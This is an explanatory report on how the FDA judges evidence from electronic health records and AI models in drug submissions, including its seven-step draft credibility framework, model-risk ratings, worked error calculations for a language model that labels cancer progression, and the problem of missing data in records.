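# How the FDA Reviews Medical Evidence That AI Models Derive from Patient Records

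## What this evidence is and how FDA reviews it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and many kinds of medical devices in the United States. Most of the evidence that a drug works has come from clinical trials, in which researchers recruit patients, assign them to a treatment and record what happens on forms designed for the trial. A growing number of submissions also use the records that hospitals and clinics keep of ordinary care, and information that machine-learning models derive from those records. The company or other party that submits this evidence and is responsible for it is called the sponsor.

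People often confuse real-world data (RWD) with real-world evidence (RWE). In the framework for its RWE program, FDA (2018) defines RWD as routinely collected data on patients' health or care, including health records, insurance claims, disease registries and readings from mobile devices. RWE is the clinical evidence on a product's use, benefits or risks that comes from analyzing those data. FDA distinguishes the two because either can fail alone, since good records can be analyzed badly and even a careful analysis can't recover an outcome that nobody recorded.

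Randomized trials can use real-world data. One of the framework's examples is ADAPTABLE, a trial designed to randomly assign 20,000 patients with heart disease to one of two aspirin doses and to collect data on deaths, heart attacks and strokes from health records and insurance claims. Those outcome data are real-world data, even though the random assignment is as strict as in any other trial.

Since 16 November 2026, FDA has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its new public documents under Executive Order 14434 (FDA, 2026). This report uses "AI", the term in FDA's earlier documents, which remain unchanged.

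### What a health record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record a clinic or hospital keeps of a patient's care. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (Talukdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents: demographics, visits, laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions, codes for diagnoses and procedures, clinical notes, pathology reports and images. Some of this is in coded fields that a computer can count directly. Much of the rest is free text, which contains misspellings and each doctor's own shorthand, but also doctors' reasoning and the details of complicated cases.

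EHRs are hard to use as evidence partly because, as Talukdar and colleagues point out, they began as tools for administration and billing. Institutions also differ in how they define and record the same thing. A billing code may show that a patient had a scan, but the result is probably in a paragraph that a radiologist dictated. In a traditional trial, dedicated staff see patients on a schedule and collect specified data by standard procedures. In ordinary care, a patient who feels well may skip the scan, so the record has no measurement.

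Sponsors accept these drawbacks because there is so much data. Flatiron Health's oncology database alone covers about 4 million cancer patients from more than 280 US clinics, according to the survey. That is too many charts to read by hand, which is a large part of the reason for using models.

### Three jobs for a model

A sponsor might test a new drug for a cancer that has returned after earlier treatment. Every patient in the trial gets the drug, so the trial has no comparison group. The sponsor therefore builds an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial, using the records of past patients who had the same cancer and received older treatments. It wants to know how many of them had a response, meaning that the tumor shrank substantially. The records have no coded field for response, so the sponsor has a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, read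 each past patient's notes and mark "response" or "no response".

This example is invented, but FDA has accepted something close to it. The agency first approved Blincyto (blinatumomab), a drug for a form of acute leukemia, based on a trial in which every patient received the drug. The comparison came from 694 similar patients, whose data researchers drew from more than 2,000 patient records at European and US sites. The precedent is limited, however, because FDA granted accelerated approval and required a randomized trial afterwards to verify the benefit.

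The language model in the example turns records into study variables, which researchers have long done with written rules. NIH's *Modernizing Research and Evidence (MoRE) Glossary* reproduces an FDA definition of a computable phenotype as a condition or characteristic that a computerized query can find using a defined set of data elements and logical expressions. For example, a rule might require a lymphoma code and two chemotherapy orders within sixty days. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but a language model has no list of conditions to inspect, so trust in it has to come mostly from checking its answers against the charts.

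A model can also help to estimate the treatment's effect. The past patients in the example may have been older or sicker than the people in the trial, and either difference could change how many tumors shrank. This problem is called confounding, which means that the compared groups differ in something besides the treatment that also affects the outcome. One common remedy is to have a model estimate how likely a patient with a given age, disease stage and treatment history was to be in the trial group. The analyst then gives more weight to the past patients who most resemble the trial's. Chart review cannot show whether the estimated effect is right, because no chart records what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. I think this is the most important difference between estimating an effect and reading notes, and a high accuracy score for reading notes does not show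 that the estimated effect is right.

In the remaining case, the model is the product clinicians use, such as software trained on hospital images that marks suspicious areas on a new scan. FDA reviews the model as a medical device. Its mistakes affect patients through the clinicians who rely on it, whereas mistakes in reading old notes affect patients through decisions about drugs.

At a drug-development conference in June 2026, Hussein Ezzeldin of FDA's drug center said that AI is good at finding patterns, extracting features from large amounts of data and identifying patients, but not at finding rare events (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*).

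### Counting a model's errors

Simple arithmetic with invented counts shows why rarity causes problems. Suppose expert reviewers read the charts of 1,000 past patients and decide who had a response. The sponsor checks the model against their decisions, which serve as the reference standard, meaning the best available determination of the truth.

| | Experts: response | Experts: no response | Total |
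|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model: response | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Model: no response | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the model finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves out, here 760 of 800, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 180 of 220, or about 82%.

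If only 40 of the 1,000 patients had a response, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 36 of the 40. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 960, or 48 people. PPV would fall to 36 of 84, about 43%, so more than half of the flagged responses would be false.

The errors also change the result the sponsor cares about, which is the new drug's advantage over older treatments. In the table, the model's response rate for past patients is 22%, while the experts found 20%, so the older treatments look slightly better than they were and the new drug's advantage looks slightly smaller. When there are 40 true responses, the model's rate is 8.4% and the true rate is 4%. A model that missed more true responses than it wrongly added would make the new drug's advantage look larger than it was.

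### Who reviews the evidence, and against what standard

Three FDA centers review this evidence. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews drugs, including many antibody drugs. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) covers vaccines, blood products, gene therapies and some devices. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles most devices, including software. The Oncology Center of Excellence works with all three on cancer products, so CDER would review the drug in the running example with the oncology center involved.

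Reviewers who encounter unfamiliar real-world evidence can consult a specialist subcommittee at CDER, whose members also come from the other two centers and the oncology center. According to FDA's *CBER and CDER RWE Program*, the subcommittee advises on whether the data, methods and study design are good enough to support a decision, but does not make the decision itself. In the speech *Regulatory Submissions with Real-World Evidence*, FDA principal deputy commissioner Brenner (2025) announced FDA-RWE-ACCELERATE, a wider effort to bring together experts from all the centers and make the agency's use of such evidence more consistent.

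The law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness for a drug. According to FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the statute requires this evidence to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its labeling claims. Under FDA's regulations, such an investigation needs, among other things, a suitable control, measures against bias and a reliable way to assess each patient's response. These requirements are meant to distinguish the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation.

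That standard doesn't require the investigation to be a randomized trial. The draft states that observational studies can qualify, and it lists a historical control, a group treated at an earlier time, among the recognized kinds of control. It also warns that externally controlled trials often have a high potential for bias. One of its conditions for relying on them is that researchers define and assess the outcome in comparable ways in both groups. This condition is hard for the sponsor in the running example to meet because doctors in the trial measure tumors on scheduled scans, while the language model has only what an oncologist happened to write.

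FDA is also changing how many investigations it expects by default. The earlier default was two. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft as moving the default to one investigation with confirmatory evidence, which the statute already allowed where FDA judges it sufficient. If the draft becomes final, the confirmatory evidence will presumably matter more.

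Before approving a drug, FDA must find substantial evidence that it is effective and also conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. The statute requires biological products to be "safe, pure, and potent". FDA has long interpreted potency to include effectiveness, and it generally looks for substantial evidence of effectiveness for these products too.

Devices must meet a different standard, a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury, and the law lets it consider a broader range of scientific evidence than the drug standard does. How much clinical evidence a device needs depends on its risk and its route to market.

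### How the Cures Act brought real-world evidence into drug review

FDA used this kind of evidence long before a law addressed it, mostly to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. By August 2018 its Sentinel System, a network for querying insurance claims and pharmacy data, held data on more than 100 million people. But FDA wrote in 2018 that it had accepted real-world evidence of a drug's effectiveness in support of approval only "in limited instances", mainly for cancers and rare diseases.

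The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, added a section to the U.S. Code titled *Utilizing real world evidence*. The section required FDA to set up a program to evaluate the use of such evidence to support a new indication (a new approved use) for a drug already on the market and to meet requirements for studies after approval. Neither purpose includes a first approval, which the sponsor in the running example wants, but another clause leaves FDA free to use real-world evidence for other purposes where it finds a sufficient basis.

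Congress originally defined real-world evidence as data from sources other than "randomized" clinical trials, and in 2017 it changed "randomized" to "traditional." Under the original wording, a trial like ADAPTABLE would have fallen outside the definition because it assigned patients at random.

The Act also set deadlines. FDA published its framework in December 2018 and proposed guidance in December 2021. When FDA issued the final version in August 2023, Bloomberg Law reported that the guidance fulfilled the Act's requirement. The framework does not cover devices, for which FDA had issued separate guidance in August 2017. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) updates and expands the 2017 recommendations.

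The Act's section on this evidence does not alter the standards of evidence for drugs or biological products, expressly including the substantial evidence standard. A sponsor that uses a language model must therefore meet the same standard as one that runs a conventional trial.

### Law, final guidance and draft guidance

Statutes and regulations bind both sponsors and FDA. FDA also issues nonbinding guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking and recommends a way to satisfy the law, but a sponsor may choose another way that also satisfies it. "Should" in a guidance document means that FDA recommends something, but any specific legal requirement the document cites is still binding.

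A draft guidance has even less standing than a final one. FDA issues it for comment, marks it "not for implementation", and does not treat it as representing the agency's thinking until it is final. Drafts are still often the best available sign of what reviewers will ask, so sponsors would be unwise to ignore them. But a draft can stay a draft for a long time. FDA first issued its draft on substantial evidence in December 2019 and revised it in June 2026, still as a draft. It is meant to replace a final guidance from 1998.

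Officials' remarks carry less weight than either. Under former commissioner Marty Makary, FDA sometimes announced policy changes in journal articles or at press conferences, according to BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas has since confirmed that Makary's informal statements are not official policy. As of late July 2026, the leadership change had not altered FDA's policies on how sponsors use AI.

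The sponsor in the running example has final FDA guidance, issued in July 2024, only for the health records. FDA's guidance on external controls, from February 2023, and on AI models, from January 2025, was still in draft in June 2026.

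## The seven-step credibility assessment for drug submissions

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on AI models in drug submissions. It proposes seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning that the sponsor has collected enough evidence to trust the model's performance in one specific role. The sponsor defines the question the model helps to answer, defines the model's role and judges the risk of relying on it. The sponsor then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, reports the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

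FDA took the main ideas for the question, the role and the risk rating from ASME V&V40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices. The society wrote it for physics-based models, which start from known equations. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from data, so FDA's later steps go into much more detail about where those data came from.

FDA also drew on its own experience, citing over 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers and over 300 submissions with AI components when it announced the draft in the Federal Register on 7 January 2025. By June 2026 the drug and biologics centers had received more than 1,000 such submissions, most of them in oncology, according to an official whom Eglovitch quoted.

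### Which uses of AI the draft covers

The draft applies when a model produces information or data that support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The decision may be FDA's, such as an approval, or a company's under FDA's rules, such as releasing a batch of vials. FDA's examples of AI use include processing real-world data to assess outcomes, which is what the language model does in the running example.

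FDA's draft excludes drug discovery, the search for promising molecules. It also excludes "operational efficiencies", such as allocating staff or drafting the submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The sponsor could therefore use a language model to help write the report on its external control without assessing that model's credibility under the draft, but it could not skip the assessment for the model that decides which past patients' tumors shrank. The draft also does not cover how to tell whether a model is a medical device.

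The boundary is unclear in places. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft at FDA's drug center and has since moved to industry, said the "tricky" part was AI in trial operations and manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach*). She added that a company might not describe these uses in its submission, but FDA inspectors can still examine them. She wanted more guidance on them.

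### The question, the context of use and the risk

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For a new trial, the sponsor proposes a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home.

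The question of interest is which participants can safely skip the hospital stay. The context of use is what the model does and how much the answer depends on it. Here the model sorts participants into low and high risk, and that classification alone determines where they spend the next 24 hours. FDA wants the sponsor to state whether other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies, will help answer the question.

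Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision would be. Model risk is high for Drug A because both ratings are high. Influence is high because the decision depends only on the model's output, and consequence is high because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

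Drug B is an injectable sold in multidose vials. An AI system checks images of every vial for the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high again. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, which makes the model's influence low. FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The sponsor rates decision consequence separately from how it uses the model, so adding other evidence can lower the model's influence but not the consequence. The risk rating applies to a specific use, so the same language model could be low-risk when it finds charts for a doctor to read and high-risk when nobody checks its answers. FDA provides no scoring formula and leaves the ratings to the expert judgment of the sponsor and agency reviewers.

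### What the credibility plan should contain

The plan first describes the model, including its inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters, and gives the reasons for choosing that kind of model. It also describes the model's features, which are measurable properties such as a patient's age or a laboratory value.

The plan then covers three kinds of data. The model learns from training data. Developers use tuning data to compare candidate models and settings, and they hold back test data to measure the finished model's performance. Engineers often call tuning data "validation data", a term FDA avoids in this context. The sponsor explains how it collected, labeled and split the training and tuning data, and why they are relevant and reliable enough for this use.

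FDA asks about the learning method, the training settings and the precautions against overfitting, which occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. If the developer started from a pre-trained model, the sponsor should identify that model's training data and explain how the developer built or obtained the model. This matters most for language models, because companies that use them almost always start from one that someone else trained.

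The test data should be independent of all the data the developers used earlier. FDA suggests taking them from a different clinical trial or health system and asks the sponsor to justify any overlap. The sponsor should also describe the method used to establish the correct answers and how well it performs. For example, if oncologists' chart reviews are the reference standard, the sponsor could report how often two oncologists reading the same chart agreed.

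The draft lists many possible performance measures, including sensitivity, specificity and PPV, and FDA wants a confidence interval with each estimate. The interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of cases. For the 90% sensitivity in the earlier table, based on 200 true cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 93%. With 20 true cases, the same sensitivity would have an interval of about 70% to 97%. A reviewer could reasonably accept the first result but ask for more data after the second.

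If people work with the model, the sponsor should test them together. A doctor may catch the model's mistakes, or may trust the model too much and accept answers that a careful reading would have corrected. Testing the model alone can't show which happens.

The plan should also state the method's limitations and possible biases, and describe how the sponsor checked the code for errors. FDA may request only minimal information for some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on the list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria.

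### The report and the five ways forward

FDA recommends that the sponsor discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. The sponsor then writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any departures from the plan.

The sponsor may include the report in a regulatory submission or in the documents for a meeting with FDA, or keep it and provide it on request, for example during an inspection. FDA wants the sponsor to settle which of these it will do in early discussions with the agency. In drug safety monitoring after approval, for example, companies generally keep documents about their processes on file, and FDA accepts that a sponsor may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first.

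Finally, the sponsor and FDA consider whether the evidence is strong enough for the model's risk. If either finds that it isn't, FDA describes five ways forward, which Drug A can illustrate:

- The sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. A physician might also assess each participant before anyone goes home.
- It can test the model more rigorously or add development data, perhaps from participants in other trials of the drug.
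- It can add controls that reduce the risk, such as a nurse's visit and a wearable monitor for everyone who goes home.
- It can change the modeling approach, for instance by replacing a complex model with a simpler one.
- It can conclude that the model is inadequate for this use, and then reject or revise the context of use. Every participant might stay in hospital after all, with the model only helping to decide whom nurses check most often.

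FDA's examples stop after the risk rating because, the agency explains, the right tests depend on details of a development program that invented examples can't capture. For most AI uses in drug review, FDA assesses output that a model produced at one point in time, but a model that stays in use, such as one in a factory, also needs continuing checks.

### Where to discuss a model with FDA early

FDA "strongly encourages" sponsors to discuss a model's risk and the testing plan early. The sponsor should bring at least the question of interest, the context of use, the risk rating and the proposed tests, and can work out the details after hearing FDA's views. FDA lists several channels for these discussions, depending on what the model does.

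| Planned use of AI | Where to discuss it |
|---|---|
| Part of a specific drug's development | A formal meeting with FDA |
| A study that uses real-world data | The Real-World Evidence Program |
| Design or conduct of a late-stage trial | CDER Center for Clinical Trial Innovation |
| A novel trial design | Complex Innovative Trial Design Meeting Program |
| A tool that FDA could qualify for use in drug development | The qualification programs for drug development tools |
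| Modeling to guide a drug's development | Model-Informed Drug Development Paired Meeting Program |
| Safety monitoring after approval | Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which gives no advice on compliance |
| Manufacturing | CDER's Emerging Technology Program or CBER's Advanced Technologies Team |

The sponsor in the running example would probably request a formal meeting about its drug and contact the Real-World Evidence Program. The qualification programs are also open to parties other than sponsors, so a software company could ask FDA to qualify an algorithm that assesses trial outcomes, instead of leaving each customer to defend it separately.

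### The running example, step by step

So far the sponsor's language model has marked whether past patients' tumors shrank. Suppose the sponsor also has it look for progression, meaning that the cancer grew or spread. This illustration uses invented numbers and is not one of FDA's examples.

The wording of the sponsor's question can change the risk rating. If the question is "Does the new drug work?", many kinds of evidence bear on it, so the language model's influence would look small. The model may be the only source of evidence for a narrower question, such as what share of comparable past patients saw their disease progress within six months of starting an older treatment. The sponsor has an incentive to choose the broad question, but the narrow one is closer to FDA's Drug A example and describes what the model does.

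To define the context of use, the sponsor writes that the model will read six months of oncologists' notes and scan reports for each of 400 past patients and label the patient "progression" or "no progression". The sponsor uses the share with progression directly in the comparison with the trial. Nobody checks the labels against the charts, and no other data source records progression.

The model's influence is high because its marks alone determine the result. The decision consequence is also high because, if the model marks progression too often, the older treatments look worse than they were, and FDA could approve a drug that is no better than what patients already had. Together, these two ratings make the model risk high.

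The sponsor then writes its plan, which fixes the model version and the instructions the model receives. The test will use 300 charts from a hospital network that supplied none of the development charts, and two oncologists will read each chart without seeing the model's answer. False marks of progression make the new drug look better, so the sponsor sets a minimum specificity of 95% before anyone sees the results, though FDA reviewers could ask for a different figure. The plan doesn't describe the pre-training data because the company that sells the language model won't disclose them.

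In the sponsor's test, the oncologists find progression in 180 charts, and the model identifies 171 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. It correctly finds no progression in only 96 of the other 120. Specificity is 80%, with a confidence interval of about 72% to 86%, well below the minimum.

In the report, the sponsor gives these results and explains one departure from the plan. The vendor withdrew the original model version, so the sponsor tested its replacement. The sponsor would probably include the report in the marketing application, since the claim that the drug works depends on the comparison.

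To judge whether the model is adequate, the sponsor considers how these error rates would affect the external control. Suppose 240 of the 400 past patients, or 60%, really had progression. The model would find 228 of them and wrongly add 32 others, giving 260, or 65%. If 60% of the trial's patients also had progression and the two groups were otherwise alike, the new drug would be no better than the older treatments, but it would appear five percentage points better.

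### How human review lowers the risk

The sponsor decides to reduce the model's influence. Oncologists will review every chart that the model marks as progression, because incorrect marks on these charts can make the drug look better than it is. The oncologists' decisions will replace the model's marks.

The reviewers shouldn't know what the model decided about each chart, because they may just agree with it. If they received only marked charts, they would know that the model had marked every one, so the sponsor mixes in a random half of the 140 charts that the model left unmarked.

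If the reviewers make no mistakes, they reject the 32 false marks and keep the 228 true ones. Counting only those 228 would give a progression rate of 57%, which is slightly too low because the model missed 12 cases. This would make the new drug look worse than it is. But the reviewers should also find about six of the missed cases in their random half of the unmarked charts, from which the sponsor can estimate that the model missed about 12 in all. Adding those 12 brings the estimate back to 60%.

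In this new context of use, the model sorts charts for reviewers, and its answers go unchecked only on the unmarked charts, which nobody reads. By analogy with the vials, the risk would probably fall to medium, though FDA could disagree.

| Use of the model | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
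| FDA's Drug B: staff also measure a sample of vials | Low | High | Medium |
| Illustration: the model alone identifies progression | High | High | High |
| Illustration: oncologists decide every marked case | Lower | High | Probably medium |

The sponsor would have to test the reviewers and the model together under the new arrangement. It would also save little work, because the oncologists would read 330 of the 400 charts. They might as well read the other 70 and skip the model. This kind of review makes more sense when the outcome is uncommon and the model marks only a small share of a large number of charts.

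### Objections in the public docket

FDA asked for comments by 7 April 2025, especially on how well the framework matched industry's experience and whether companies had enough ways to consult the agency. It kept accepting comments after the deadline, and the docket had 113 comments by late August, according to *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a discussion of the draft by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The industry groups PhRMA and BIO supported much of the approach but wanted to know at which stage to consult FDA and through which program.

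Many commenters wanted the draft to be more specific. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity for any use, and no limit on how much a model's performance may decline before the sponsor must retest it. CHPA (2025), the trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines, requested thresholds for such declines, as well as a decision tree or a set of tiers with examples of low-, medium- and high-risk models.

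A single minimum for all uses would be a mistake because, as the earlier calculation showed, PPV also depends on how common the outcome is. Examples would be more useful, particularly if FDA explained which results it accepted for a given use and risk, and why.

Commenters also found the risk ratings vague. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, reported that the Critical Path Institute, a drug development nonprofit, wanted the risk matrix explained more clearly. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that FDA seemed to view risk broadly when describing the draft's scope, but its examples concerned risk to patients, not risk to the information behind a decision.

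That criticism matters for health records. A language model that misreads a six-year-old note can cause harm later by helping an ineffective drug reach the market, even though the mistake doesn't endanger the patient in the note. FDA's definition of decision consequence is broad enough to include such harm, but neither of the agency's examples shows how to rate it.

BIO wanted FDA to state that sponsors need not submit a plan or report for models with little or no risk. The draft allows less documentation for these models but has no explicit exemption.

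The objection about proprietary models is harder to answer. Smaller companies often buy a model from a vendor and may be unable to see its training data or change how it works. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the sponsor still answers to FDA for a model it had little part in developing. Al-Faruque reported that BIO proposed that FDA find a way to get information about such models while protecting the vendor's trade secrets. CHPA suggested that FDA give examples of sufficient disclosure, such as summaries of how a vendor developed and tested its model and what kind of data it used.

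An independent test can make up for some of what the sponsor doesn't know about the model. The sponsor in the illustration could measure the model's errors on 300 charts without knowing its pre-training data. But it couldn't rule out that some of those charts were in the pre-training data, or predict which unusual patients the model would misread. FDA asks for information "as applicable" and in proportion to the risk, so a sponsor could offer a larger test and human review in place of details it can't get. An early meeting is a good time to ask whether reviewers would accept that.

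The draft also has no specific advice on generative AI, the technology behind language models, and many commenters objected to that. The running example therefore relies on general recommendations FDA wrote for all kinds of models.

### The case for leaving room for judgment

Fakhouri defended the flexible approach in an interview with Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's*. She said FDA had deliberately avoided telling sponsors exactly which steps would make a model credible, and that companies were now reading the guidance as conservatively as possible because they feared inspections. In one case, a large drug company tried to apply decades-old software validation guidance to a language model. Companies following that guidance used to take screenshots of every click in a program to show inspectors that it worked reproducibly. Fakhouri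 called this approach "insane" for a tool that can give different answers to the same request.

Detailed rules might make the problem worse, since companies could keep following them long after the technology had changed. Troutman Pepper Locke similarly argued that an example has to be specific to be useful, but then leaves out many other situations.

But companies are cautious partly because they don't know what FDA will accept. Fakhouri herself now urges her former colleagues to publish more use cases and to show how they expect companies to validate AI tools. Anindita Saha of FDA's device center also said in June 2026 that "industry wants practical examples and practical use cases", according to Eglovitch. FDA could publish several worked examples that go beyond the risk rating and still let sponsors use other methods. This would be the most useful change to the draft, and one example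 should involve a language model reading health records.

### The draft's status in December 2026

FDA appears not to have finalized the draft by early December 2026. In mid-2026, the drug center's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News listed it as "still pending finalization". The center's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) doesn't show when a final version might come, because it covers only new and revised drafts.

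In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the center had added a supplement on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its guidance agenda. The supplement could address Fakhouri's complaint about old validation rules, but the agenda doesn't bind FDA.

The agency's leadership has changed repeatedly in the meantime. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. Jeremy Walsh, FDA's first chief AI officer, left days later, and FDA had announced no successor by 19 May (DiAngelo, Gaffney and Pagliarulo, 2026, *More FDA leaders are departing*). Kyle Diamantas served as acting commissioner until his resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). His successor is Sara Brenner, who in 2025 announced FDA's wider effort to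 review real-world evidence more consistently. She is also an acting commissioner, and acting heads can typically serve for 210 days (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*).

These departures have had little visible effect on the draft. Makary and Walsh were more closely associated with FDA's own use of AI and with projects they announced in press releases. DiAngelo and colleagues considered such projects less likely to last than policies set out in rules or guidance. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice in July that it was unclear who now led AI efforts across the agency, but that she expected no change in policy on sponsors' use of AI.

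The loss of experienced staff may matter more than the change of commissioners. Fakhouri, listed on the draft's cover as the drug center's contact, left in 2025. She told Trang that job cuts that year also eliminated the policy office that helped new-drug reviewers learn about and apply new guidance. She worried that less experienced reviewers would be more risk-averse, which would be a problem for a framework that depends so heavily on their judgment. She told PharmaVoice that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year, which she called "very slow" in the age of AI.

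## Whether the health records are fit for use

A language model could read every note correctly and still give the wrong progression rate, because some patients' progression was never recorded. Oncologists checking the model's answers against the same charts wouldn't catch the error, since the progression is missing from those charts. FDA therefore asks separately whether the records are fit for use, meaning relevant to the question and reliable.

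For drugs, the main document is FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), a final guidance on health records and insurance claims. Al-Faruque reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records* (2024) that FDA kept the guidance close to the 2021 draft, although the medical technology industry had asked for more flexibility. For devices, FDA issued its final guidance in December 2025. At a town hall in February 2026, FDA officials said device sponsors should generally be ready to include the newly recommended information from 17 February.

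The sponsor in the running example is developing a drug, so the device guidance doesn't apply to it. But that guidance is newer and more specific on several points, particularly who may see the outcomes and when.

### Data that can answer the question

The FDA considers data relevant if they include the study's key variables and enough representative patients. The key variables are the treatment, the outcome and the covariates (other characteristics that could affect the result, such as age or disease stage). Data are reliable if they are accurate, complete and traceable to their origin. The FDA does not set minimum thresholds for relevance or reliability.

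The sponsor should settle the study question before choosing a data source. A company that has already paid for a database may be tempted to do the reverse. In the running example, it might study how long past patients stayed on treatment, which is easy to count, instead of whether their cancer progressed.

Even the treatment can be hard to identify. A patient may pick up an injectable drug from a pharmacy, which records it under one coding system, or receive it from a doctor, who bills for it under another. A search that uses only one system misses some treated patients. Outside hospitals and infusion centers, records usually show that a doctor prescribed a drug or a pharmacy dispensed it, but not whether the patient took it.

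FDA considers outpatient data without hospital records generally unsuitable for studying an outcome that usually puts people in hospital. It also considers a source a poor choice if the outcome depends on frequent laboratory tests that doctors don't normally order. The sponsor's external control has a similar problem with scans. If a past patient's cancer grew in the fifth month but the next scan was in the seventh, the record shows no progression at six months. The trial's scheduled scans would probably have caught the growth by then.

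Follow-up has to be long enough for the outcome to appear, and patients have to keep using the same health system. FDA notes in the device guidance that people may travel to a specialist hospital for a procedure but go to a nearby one in an emergency. The specialist hospital's records would then miss some of the worst complications. Another gap matters for the running example. According to the drug guidance, patients with rare cancers often join experimental trials, and their ordinary records may not fully cover that care.

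A source may also have fewer usable patients than it seems to. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients received a device and the analyst matches each of them with a different one of the other 900. The analysis then drops 800 patients. The FDA wants sponsors to allow for this loss when they plan the size of a study. A later section covers whether the remaining patients resemble the people who will use the product.

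### When codes and medical practice change

Records collected over many years may not mean the same thing throughout. The FDA gives the example of immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a disorder that causes low platelet counts. Its code is 287.31 in the older US diagnosis system and D69.3 in the newer one. A study covering both periods needs both codes, and the sponsor should check that patients with either code meet the clinical definition of the disease.

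Other changes are not obvious in the data. Laboratories replace their tests, insurers change which drugs they cover, and doctors adopt new criteria for a diagnosis. During a pandemic, people avoid clinics, so their existing illnesses may look milder or disappear from the record. Insurance claims can also change after they are filed, because insurers correct them while deciding what to pay.

FDA asks sponsors to describe such changes and how they might affect the results. In the running example, better scanners could detect small growths that older ones missed. Progression would then seem to become more common even if the disease and its treatment stayed the same. An external control from ten years ago might therefore make the new drug look worse, or it might make the drug look better if treatment has improved since then.

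### When the record is silent

FDA distinguishes missing information that a health system meant to collect, such as a tumor stage field left blank, from information that nobody meant to collect. The second kind makes the source less relevant to the study. To show how much the reason matters, FDA gives the example of a laboratory result, which may be missing because the doctor did not order the test, the patient did not have it, the laboratory did not store the result, or someone lost it while preparing the data.

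The same applies to progression. In the following invented cases, the sponsor finds no sign of progression in the chart.

| What happened | What the chart contains | Where the sponsor could look |
|---|---|---|
| A scan showed that the cancer had not grown | A scan report | The report answers the question |
| The patient felt well and skipped the scan | No scan report | Later visits and scans |
| The patient had a scan at another hospital | No scan report | Insurance claims or the other hospital's records |
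| The patient died at home | No further visits | Death records |
| The hospital lost the report when it changed systems | No scan report | The old system or a paper copy |

Only the first patient's chart is evidence that the cancer didn't progress. Suppose that of the sponsor's 400 past patients, 200 have documented progression within six months, 120 have a scan showing none, and 80 have no usable information. If the sponsor counts the 80 as "no progression", the progression rate is 50%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 200 of 320, or 62.5%. If it counts them as "progression", the rate is 70%.

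If 60% of the patients in the trial had progression, the new drug could look ten percentage points worse than the older treatments or ten points better, depending on what the sponsor assumes about these 80 people. The drug looks better only if more than 40 of them progressed. Even a perfectly accurate language model would not narrow this range.

Statistical methods can fill in missing values, but they rely on assumptions, such as that the data are "missing at random." This means that, among patients with the same recorded data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. For example, older patients might skip more scans, but patients of the same age would skip them equally often whether or not their cancer had progressed. The assumption fails if patients stop coming because their cancer has progressed, and analysts usually can't tell from the available data whether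 this has happened. FDA therefore asks sponsors to justify their assumptions and repeat the analysis under different ones.

US health records generally include a death only when the patient dies under medical care. FDA warns against excluding everyone who disappears from the records or assuming that they all died. Either choice is likely to bias a study whose outcome includes deaths. Linking the records to death registries helps, though the registries also have gaps.

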